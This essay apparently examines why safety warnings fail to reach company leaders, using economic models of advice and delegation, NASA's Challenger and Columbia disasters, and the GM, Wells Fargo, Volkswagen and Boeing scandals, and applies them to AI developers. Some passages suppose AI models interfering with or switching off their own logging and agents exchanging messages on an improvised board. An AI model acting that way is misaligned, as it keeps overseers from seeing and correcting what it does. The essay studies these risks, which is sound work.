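A release is often a yes-or-no decision, and delegating such a decision may change nothing. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that when an uninformed principal relies on an informed agent's advice, the outcome is the same as under delegation, provided the agent's bias is small. Suppose the chief executive would release any model with a risk below 0.5, and his gain or loss from a release is proportional to how far the risk is from 0.5. The product team would release anything below 0.6. The average risk is 0.3 when the team recommends release and 0.8 when it recommends against, so he follows its advice in both cases. Models with a risk between 0.5 and 0.6 are therefore released whether he or the team makes the decision.

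A safety team that would release only below 0.4 gets its way just as reliably, and holds back the models between 0.4 and 0.5. In the theoretical model, both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In practice, a company can release a delayed model next month but can't recall weights it has published. The chief executive's preferences may also be a poor standard. If the public wants 0.1 more caution than he does, a safety team with that same bias would match the public's preference, while a product team with the opposite bias would miss it by 0.2.

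An adviser may also slant a comparison. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's ranking of several projects but ignores the value of choosing none. To keep the decision-maker from rejecting them all, the adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better over one that both of them would prefer. A product team recommending one of three candidate models could do the same if it ignored the value of not releasing any.

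A chief executive who keeps the right to decide may still leave the decision to others. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't studied a proposal does best to approve it, unless her aims and her subordinate's are too far apart. If the chief executive independently studies one release in ten, and the team reaches a firm view on nine in ten, the team in effect decides 81% of the time. Overload and urgency raise that share. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before looking into anything and then have little choice but to accept it.

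In this model, a subordinate investigates harder when his boss is unlikely to overrule him, so delegating a decision to him increases his initiative but reduces her control. Delegation can also make him more forthcoming. Suppose he has background information that would help her investigate for herself. If she has the final say, he compares the share of his ideal benefit that he would get from her preferred option with the chance that he will be informed and get his own way when she is uninformed. If the share is 40% and he has a 70% chance of being informed, he keeps quiet. If the decision is already his, she can't overrule him, and her knowledge can only help him.

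Deimen and Szalay (2016) let the expert choose what to study and reach the opposite recommendation, that the decision-maker always does better to ask for advice than to delegate. An expert who will make the decision learns only what bears on his own interests, while one who has to persuade somebody else also learns what that person cares about. For an AI developer, which recommendation applies depends on who writes the test plan. A product team with release authority has little reason to run an evaluation whose result matters only to others, but an executive who can require particular tests removes much of Deimen and Szalay's objection to delegation.

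Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the boss can stop it later at a cost. The boss then intervenes only when the two disagree strongly. Long training runs resemble this, and stopping one becomes more expensive as the company builds plans around the AI model. Executives may also enjoy making decisions and so keep some they would do better to delegate. Dessein and Holden (2021) found in a theoretical model that this hoarding is especially severe at the top of the hierarchy.

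### Advisers who disagree

The chief executive can also ask both teams. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, models a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts, one after the other. If both want less caution than he does, he can learn no more from the two than from the less biased one alone, because neither has a reason to expose the other's understatement. If their biases point in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. For example, if a product manager describes a risk of 0.6 as 0.5, a safety lead who wants more caution has a reason to correct the figure.

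The safety lead would also like to raise an accurate 0.5, so the chief executive can't believe every objection. Krishna and Morgan showed that a single round of advice never reveals everything, but that a second round, in which the first expert can reply, sometimes does. The chief executive may therefore learn more from a meeting where each side answers the other than from two memos. Ambrus and a co-author found that consulting several experts can be strictly better than delegating the decision to one of them.

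Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) supports opposed advisers for a different reason, which is that they are easier to motivate to look for evidence. Suppose a company can reward an investigator only according to the decision it takes. If she finds equally strong evidence of danger and of safety, the two cancel out, and the decision and her reward are the same as if she had found nothing. This makes it hard to motivate one person to search for both. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes her way, will both search. But each also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other, so the arrangement relies on the other being able to find it herself.

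Vaccari, in *Efficient communication in organizations* (2026), considers yes-or-no decisions where advisers can misreport but lose something by doing so. An earlier version (2022) concludes that the only way of organising the advice that is efficient, resistant to collusion and free of needless complexity is adversarial and public, so consulting each side privately would not qualify. Feess and Walzl, in *Why it Pays to Conceal* (2006), caution that a principal who already relies on an agent to detect bad projects does not necessarily benefit from a second source. A safety lead and a product manager also have the same bias, despite their opposed job titles, if their bonuses depend on the same launch.

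### Predictions, and what the models take for granted

Records could be used to test these theories. If career incentives make evaluators into yes-men, their estimates should move towards a leader's known opinion even when the leader is alarmed, and estimates written before they hear that opinion should vary more than those written after. A simple bias towards release would push reports only towards release. If Levitt and Snyder are right, staff should raise problems more readily when the likely response is a change they can accept than when it is cancellation, and people who did not build the model should raise problems sooner than those who did.

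The theories of layers predict that replacing one strongly biased manager will do more to change what executives hear than removing layers of management will. Mahzoon's version also predicts that the first written account should already lack much of what the logs contain. Ways for evaluators to report around a manager should work better where that manager does not control their hiring and promotion. Approval rates will be harder to interpret, because an executive who accepts 95% of recommendations may be receiving good advice or may have lost real authority. Only the cases in which he looked into the matter himself can help distinguish the two.

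All of these models assume that somebody in the company knows the risk, or knows what evidence she holds and what it implies. The evaluator with six strange log entries doesn't know whether the AI model recognised the test, and another team may have the result she needs to find out. Bonuses for early warnings and debates between opposed advisers can't bring out a danger that the people involved haven't noticed. When a team at OpenAI saw AI agents exchanging messages in May 2026, its members could have been willing to report a danger but failed to recognise one.

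## How warnings get lost when nobody hides them

The second explanation is that a warning can lose its meaning even when everyone does their job honestly. This can happen when an organisation divides a hard problem among teams, sorts their findings into categories or turns repeated decisions into routine. These cases differ from the frauds and product-safety scandals where leaders knew of a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

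Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the original documents, she concluded that the investigators had misunderstood the managers' language, and that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures.

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation comes to accept what its own standards once ruled out. When a part behaves in a way its design does not allow, engineers study the problem, apply a fix and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement. They then compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes NASA accepting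 one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged seals was routine.

Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's hierarchy and specialization keep information from people without anyone deciding to conceal it. Outsiders might have been alarmed by what the space shuttle's booster engineers had come to accept, but they saw only short summaries written by those engineers and their managers.

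### A year of shrinking reports

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. From December 1982, NASA classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Hot gas eroded O-rings on several flights, and an inspection showed that one primary seal had failed. In July 1985, after that inspection, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on later launches, but he then waived it six times in a row.

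The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the two most senior officials in the launch chain, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. When the commission's chairman asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-ring problems, he answered, "Everyone, sir", and pointed to the record of NASA's pre-flight reviews. Aldrich had searched that record. One early review gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. A review in early 1985 referred back to those figures, and later ones mentioned only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The commission rejected Mulloy's claim because the reviews had not conveyed how serious the problem was and the last one did not mention it, though Mulloy may have believed he had reported it.

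Aldrich could have learned of the problem in at least five ways. If each had worked four times in five, independently of the others, all five would have failed only about once in 3,000 cases. But the pre-flight reviews and the anomaly log both depended on the same judgement at Marshall, where staff did not class erosion as an anomaly and so did not log it. The other three routes bypassed Aldrich's office: a joint engineering task force, discussions between Marshall and NASA headquarters, and a budget request for redesigned booster casings.

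### The night before the launch

On 27 January, high winds made NASA postpone the launch to 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon and agreed that the cold could make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time.

They raised this with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, and two Marshall managers understood them differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into and did not call Aldrich.

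A longer call began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, had seen much more soot behind the O-rings after the 53°F flight than after one at 75°F. But some soot had got past the O-rings on the warmer flight too, and he had no data to quantify his concern. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy later said that, in his view, Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

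Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute break from the call but took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs. Others cited an old test in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. At 11 p.m. one of them announced that the cold remained a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so Marshall's managers had not heard the engineers continue to object.

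| Time | Who heard | What they heard about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Marshall managers | Do not launch below 53°F |
| 11:00 p.m. | Marshall managers | Cold is a concern, the data are inconclusive, launch |
| 11:30 p.m. | Aldrich | Nothing |
| 5:00 a.m. | Marshall's director, William Lucas | Thiokol staff had a concern, now resolved |
| 9:00 a.m. | Moore, Aldrich and the management team | Apparently nothing |

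Mulloy called Aldrich at 11:30 p.m. and told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. NASA's written launch criteria set weather limits for the recovery area and required a discussion if conditions exceeded them. The criteria did not cover joint temperature, so Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a matter for his own level, believed it was settled, and did not mention it to Aldrich. Lucas did not tell Moore or Aldrich either, because he was outside the launch reporting chain and believed the issue had been resolved.

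Lund later explained how his position had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its managers found themselves trying to show that the boosters were not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Inconclusive data, which would normally have stopped the launch, now allowed it. The 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 8% (0.9 to the twenty-fourth power), and none of those flights had tested O-rings in such cold.

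### Pressure or shared belief

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly felt Marshall's pressure in the tone of the call and recalled no engineer speaking in favour of launching. In an earlier memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he had warned that Thiokol risked losing a flight if it did not make the joint its top priority. The commission also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

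The managers disputed this account. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Both had an interest in saying so. A better argument for them is that Marshall's senior engineer had promised not to override Thiokol, so Lund could have stopped the launch by repeating his advice. But a customer that won't overrule a contractor has more reason to persuade the contractor to change its mind.

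Pressure more convincingly explains why Thiokol reversed itself within half an hour, since its managers had no new test results and a large contract to protect. It explains less well why the reports had thinned over a year, or why the engineers themselves had agreed to keep flying. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights within the range of past experience, which by then included eroded O-rings. He objected to going outside that range. This fits Vaughan's account, in which the accepted standard had shifted before anyone applied pressure.

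Mulloy's motives are unclear from the evidence. His classification of the problem followed the written rules and also suited a manager who wanted to launch. Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have objected had they known the full story, but hindsight may have influenced them, since they testified after seven people had died.

### Columbia

In January 2003, a large piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck shuttles on every earlier mission, and according to Vaughan, the programme's manager told reporters the day after the accident, "We were comfortable with it."

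The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced part of that comfort to how NASA had classified an earlier foam loss. When foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster in October 2002, staff first recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done every previous time. Managers instead made it an "action" due after the next launch. NASA required staff to resolve serious problems before the next flight, and the schedule for building the International Space Station left almost no room for delay. Linda Ham, who went on to chair Columbia's mission management team, attended the review that accepted the case for continuing to fly. She later called it "lousy" in an email, but had not questioned it at the meeting.

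While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted military photographs of its wing, and requests for them went up by three routes. The head of a photographic working group asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager with a Top Secret clearance who knew how to obtain such images (NASA, 2011). A contractor's manager telephoned another NASA official. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering managers. When Ham learned that someone had approached the military, she asked several senior colleagues, but never the damage-assessment team, whether they had a "requirement" for images. Those she asked had none, and NASA cancelled the request 90 minutes after making it. Ham said she had spent much of that day trying to find out who wanted the images (New York Times, 2003).

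The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. A manager told its other leader that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory" need, but without images the engineers could not show how badly they needed them. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Nobody in the operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could see.

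Doubts about the analysis also got lost on the way up. Engineers assessed a piece of debris they estimated at 1,200 cubic inches, using a computer model tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage from small pieces. According to Wadler's summary of work by the information designer Edward Tufte (*Professional Issues Assessment 3*, 2013), the engineers' three reports filled 28 slides, with many of the doubts in the lower bullet points instead of the highlighted summaries. A manager then described the findings to Ham's team aloud, without showing the slides. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the board criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

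Here too, honest confusion is only part of the explanation. The board concluded that managers worried more about the foam strike's effect on the schedule than about the danger to Columbia. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if the images showed damage, nothing could be done about it, a belief that would give a manager little reason to seek the images.

### Reluctance to carry bad news

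Rocha's unsent email shows that warnings can also be lost for more personal reasons, which experimenters can study directly. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) asked participants to tell another student to phone home. Some participants learned that the news was good and others that it was bad. Those with good news were more likely to say which it was. The participants had no career at stake and were not responsible for the news, so those with bad news held back because of its content alone.

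People have some reason to be reluctant to deliver bad news. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported eleven experiments in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In one, another person told participants the result of a random draw. Participants liked that person less when the result was bad, even though the messenger had no influence on it. The dislike was stronger when bad news was unexpected, so people whose job is to find unexpected dangers may be especially disliked for reporting them.

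Markus Reitzig and Boris Maciejovsky (2015) studied managers deciding whether to pass ideas up a hierarchy, using company data and experiments. They linked managers' reluctance to pass ideas up partly to worry about how their superiors would judge them. Company data alone can't show whether an idea stopped because of the hierarchy or because it was poor, so the causal evidence has to come from the experiments.

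Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about what they kept from their bosses, and 85% recalled feeling unable at least once to raise a concern they thought important, often because they feared others would see them in a bad light. The interviews show that such silence is common and how people explain it, but they don't establish what causes it. A sample of 40 is also too small to give a reliable rate for other workplaces.

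None of these studies measured how many safety warnings a real organisation loses, and they support only part of the second explanation. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid being disliked has recognised the warning and has a personal reason to withhold it, so this case is closer to the incentive models. Structural secrecy can occur without such reluctance, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from case histories.

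### The harmless anomaly at an AI developer

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI development already shares the preconditions of earlier disasters. They list poor perception of risk, incentives that favour growth, constant rush, hostility to bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of pushing responsibility onto users. NASA lost track of the temperatures at which Challenger could safely fly, and Kroll and colleagues see a similar failure to perceive risk when AI developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety.

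Kroll and colleagues also conclude from Challenger that permission to dissent is not enough. Engineers objected, but their objections did not control the decision. The paper recommends that leaders agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Its example is the "error budget" that large technology companies use for online services. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and staff can hold back new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can still overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for each small failure to become the standard for judging the next.

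Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for common features, which weakens their argument. Plenty of organisations rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without suffering a catastrophe, and nobody can tell how much these features raise the risk without comparing the two groups. Most of their AI examples also concern biased or harmful products, and they reject discussion of dangers from hypothetical future systems, so their comparison needs to be tested separately for frontier developers.

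A counterpart to O-ring erosion would be behaviour that violates a developer's own standards and keeps recurring but has so far hurt nobody. The invented case of a model interfering with its logging program is an example. Suppose the company finds interference in 3% of test runs, releases the model anyway, and nothing bad happens. The next model interferes in 5% of runs, and a reviewer calls this broadly in line with its predecessor, much as NASA staff used "in-family" for events within past experience. When a third model reaches 8%, the report gives the behaviour one line as a known issue. Everyone involved has described it accurately. The improvised message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 may have seemed equally harmless at first.

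AI developers differ from NASA in several ways. NASA had flown the shuttle only 24 times before the Challenger disaster, whereas a developer can rerun a test thousands of times under different conditions, so it has less excuse for relying on luck. But successive AI models differ from one another more than successive O-rings did, so one model's safe record is weaker evidence that the next is safe. Harm from a model may also be harder to see. A failed booster joint destroyed Challenger in public, but a model that switches off its logging may leave no record of what it does next, so an apparent lack of harm could mean only that nobody recorded any.

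Fixed capability thresholds offer some protection, because staff compare each new model with a written standard instead of with the previous model. They don't help with behaviour that has no threshold, such as the interference with logging, or when a company loosens the standard itself. A developer's records could show whether staff moved a recurring problem to a milder category because engineers had found its cause and shown that it was harmless, or while the cause was still unknown, as happened with the foam in October 2002. In the second case, the company was normalizing the problem rather than learning about it.

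## Leaders who knew, and leaders who arranged not to know

The incentive models and the history of NASA's shuttle are both consistent with a leader who would act on a warning if it reached him intact. Under the third explanation, he either received the warning and overruled it or had arranged not to receive it, perhaps by promoting managers who never brought him problems or by leaving an obvious test unrun. If this explanation is right, clearer risk reports and extra channels would change little, because the company has enough information but lacks the will to use it.

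A leader who overrules a warning usually leaves some record of having received it. If the leader avoided the warning, the record has only gaps, which honest confusion also produces. To tell avoidance from confusion, an investigator needs evidence that somebody took a step to stop knowledge from spreading, such as deleting a figure or moving a discussion off paper. Investigators with access to internal emails looked for such steps at General Motors, Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing.

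### GM's ignition switch

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some employees knew by 2005 that the switch slipped, so the board hired a former federal prosecutor to investigate the delay.

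Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch below GM's own specification. In 2006 the same engineer authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so colleagues investigating crashes did not know for years that newer cars had a different switch. Engineers who studied the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that it also disabled the airbags, so they treated it as an inconvenience to customers and debated whether a repair was worth the money. This part of the GM case resembles the honest losses of information at NASA.

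The later years fit that account less well. By 2011, GM staff knew that airbags were repeatedly failing and that the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem unfixed for so long. The outside lawyers repeated the warning in the summer of 2013, but senior attorneys at GM did not tell the general counsel. By then an expert working for a bereaved family had taken two switches apart and compared them, which finally showed GM that the part had changed. GM took another ten months to recall the car. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, the general counsel told senators that he first heard of the defect in February 2014 and that some of his lawyers "didn't do their jobs".

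GM had also trained its staff to soften what they wrote. In a 2008 presentation, it told them to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, though Valukas found no lawyer who had said so. These habits protected GM from its own documents in court, but made a serious warning harder to recognise for anyone two levels up.

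GM's directors rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality, according to a New York Times account relayed in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*.

Prosecutors described the last two years more harshly than Valukas did. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from the spring of 2012 GM deceived its regulator and customers about a link between the switch and the airbags that some of its staff had already identified. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* quotes the government's allegation that GM took the matter "offline", outside its normal process. GM admitted misleading the regulator and forfeited $900 million, but prosecutors charged none of its executives.

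### The missing figure at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set sales targets for its branch staff so high that managers expected only half the regions to meet them. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking sales rules between January 2011 and March 2016. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which a committee of four independent directors oversaw, traces in unusual detail what happened to information about this misconduct.

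John Stumpf, the chief executive, knew by late 2013 that the retail division was dismissing roughly 1,000 people a year for such violations, about 1% of its staff. He found this reassuring because it seemed to mean the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the figure included only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in ten, about 10% of the staff were breaking the rules. In one of its main investigations, the division looked only at employees who had made at least 50 suspicious changes to customers' phone numbers within three months.

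Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, kept tight control of bad news. When one of her regional leaders talked to the bank's chief risk officer about sales pressure, Tolstedt told her to stop. The division had its own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who reported directly to Tolstedt and only loosely to the chief risk officer. When colleagues at headquarters once asked for a presentation to describe the state of the problem, Russ Anderson wrote that she would rather do that verbally, because regulators would review the slides.

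In May 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed. Stumpf read a draft of the presentation and told the people drafting it to include the number and the percentage. A new draft gave the 1% figure, but somebody removed it during a conference call. Every participant the investigators interviewed claimed not to remember that discussion. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable, even though the head of internal investigations had defended it and counted 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

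The committee instead heard that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. Its members felt blindsided even by that number and thought the problem was mainly in Southern California. Directors received accurate annual figures a year later, but learned the total of 5,300 dismissals only from the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016.

Stumpf knew the figure and wanted the board to have it, but he had misjudged what it meant. The directors concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson did keep the dismissals from the board, probably to gain freedom to fix the problem their own way rather than to encourage misconduct. That is partly a guess, because Tolstedt, on her lawyer's advice, declined to be interviewed.

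The directors had seen hints earlier. Papers for their audit committee had mentioned staff "gaming" the sales system since at least 2002, but the bank's reports on suspicious activity listed such cases under "false statement", one of 21 categories. The directors were also slow to act on their doubts. Two of them told Stumpf in December 2015 that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively, but she stayed until the following July.

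### Volkswagen's software

At Volkswagen, a manager heard the engineers' warning and understood it, as the company admitted in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017. In 2006, the company's engineers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. They designed software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and applied the full pollution controls only then. Some employees objected at a meeting late that year. The supervisor in charge decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

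In 2012, engineers began to suspect that some cars were breaking down because they were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this to two supervisors, who encouraged further concealment and told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the problem. A clearer report would not have helped, because the supervisors responded to the information by hiding it.

In 2015, one employee told the authorities the truth against his supervisors' instructions, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. A company lawyer then warned staff that they would soon be ordered to preserve documents. Engineers were told to "check" theirs, which several took to mean "delete", and thousands of files disappeared. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

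How far up the knowledge went is still disputed. Volkswagen maintained that employees below its management board had made the decision in 2006. An FBI complaint against a Volkswagen manager described a July 2015 meeting at which executives learned of the deception and approved more of it. The BBC noted that the statement Volkswagen agreed to doesn't mention this meeting. In 2018, American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until the scandal broke, with conspiracy and fraud. He denied wrongdoing.

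### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows that several Boeing employees had recognized parts of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design and did not report the simulator result to its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

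The MAX programme's chief project engineer, who had approved MCAS, told the committee he hadn't known about the pilot's slow response or that MCAS relied on one sensor. If that is true, the person with authority lacked facts that people below him had, as at NASA before Challenger. But Boeing also had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Describing MCAS as an important new function could have put that promise at risk.

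In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, warned the programme's general manager that exhausted staff were making mistakes and asked him to halt production. Pierson pointed out that the armed forces had stopped operations over less. By his account, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. Investigators did not blame the crashes on factory conditions, so this is an example of a manager overruling a warning, not evidence of what caused the crashes.

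Boeing had also measured the pressure on its staff. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out safety approvals on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey about this work, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had reason to suspect, two years before the first crash, that staff might be holding back concerns. The survey doesn't show whether pressure affected any decision about MCAS, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure.

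Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the House committee's finding that managers at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

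### Where the warnings stopped

| Company | Who knew | Where the warning stopped | Main incentive | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Engineers and company lawyers | Below the general counsel | Cost of repairs, fear of lawsuits | A lawyer hired by the board |
| Wells Fargo | Division head, her risk officer, chief executive | Between the division and the board | Sales growth | Four of the bank's directors |
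| Volkswagen | Engineers and their supervisors | With the supervisors; anything higher is in dispute | Selling diesel cars in America | Volkswagen, in a deal with prosecutors |
| Boeing | Engineers, a test pilot, some managers | Below the chief project engineer on MCAS; with the general manager on the factory | Schedule, and avoiding pilot training | Majority staff of a House committee |

In these accounts, somebody with authority usually did know, but that person was a division head, a supervisor or a company lawyer who stood between the finding and the board. Tolstedt, for example, was a leader who wouldn't listen to her staff and also a biased reporter to the directors, of the kind the cheap-talk model describes. None of the accounts establishes that a board received the whole story and decided to ignore it.

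How much better reporting changes depends on who receives the report. The Wells Fargo directors had asked for a number that existed, and a direct line to internal investigations would have given it to them. At Volkswagen, a better report to the supervisors would have been useless, but one to the management board might have helped if its members knew as little as the company maintained. Knowing about a problem also did not guarantee quick action, as GM's last ten months show.

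The two inquiries that companies commissioned, at GM and Wells Fargo, were also the mildest towards the most senior people. That may not be a coincidence, because customers and shareholders can use evidence in court that the chief executive knew, while a finding of poor communication costs the company less. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas, who led the GM inquiry, of writing a corporate defence. It argued that he had left out documents showing that GM's highest levels of management considered stalling itself a safety defect, which would undermine the claim that nobody saw the danger until they understood the effect on the airbags.

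Four directors oversaw the Wells Fargo inquiry, including the chair of the risk committee and the lead independent director, who were both involved in the events it examined. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such documents nominally independent. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the inquiry had failed even to identify the root causes. These criticisms are fair but incomplete, because the inquiry did not excuse management. The bank took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders, and the directors listed three things the board should have done better.

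Outside investigators also have motives. Prosecutors wanted a guilty plea that Volkswagen would sign, and the majority staff of a congressional committee gain attention by finding fault. Four cases are too few to tell whether the accounts differ because of who wrote them or because the companies themselves differed.

### Missing cases

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17%, the media and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. People with a formal duty to check the accounts therefore exposed fraud less often than employees did. In health care, where whistleblowers could claim a share of any money the government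 recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% elsewhere.

The same economists later estimated how many frauds go undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), they used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and exposed them to unusual scrutiny. Suppose that scrutiny uncovered fraud at 9% of those clients, while ordinary scrutiny uncovered it at 3% of similar companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny was catching a third of the frauds. The economists did find a share of roughly one-third, and they estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. The true share that goes undetected may be higher than they estimated, because the new auditors probably missed some cases too, or lower, if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies.

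A developer that underestimates how dangerous its AI model is may not be committing fraud, which is deliberate. The fraud statistics still help in reading inquiries, because they show how much of the record is missing. The 216 cases also leave out any fraud that an audit committee quietly stopped early.

A bigger gap is that only failures get inquiries. Suppose 1,000 serious warnings reach chief executives, who act on 990 and overrule ten. Nothing goes wrong in the 990 cases, so nobody investigates them, but the other ten all end in disaster. All ten inquiries would find that a leader overruled a warning, although this happened in only 1% of cases. Now suppose the executives overruled 200 warnings, and 190 of those happened to end without harm. The inquiries would look the same. The four cases show that leaders sometimes suppress or disregard warnings, but not how often. Estimating that would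 take a sample of warnings drawn before anyone knew how they turned out.

### How companies manage what they know

A company can limit what its leaders know long before anyone deletes a figure. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025) uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort these practices into four types.

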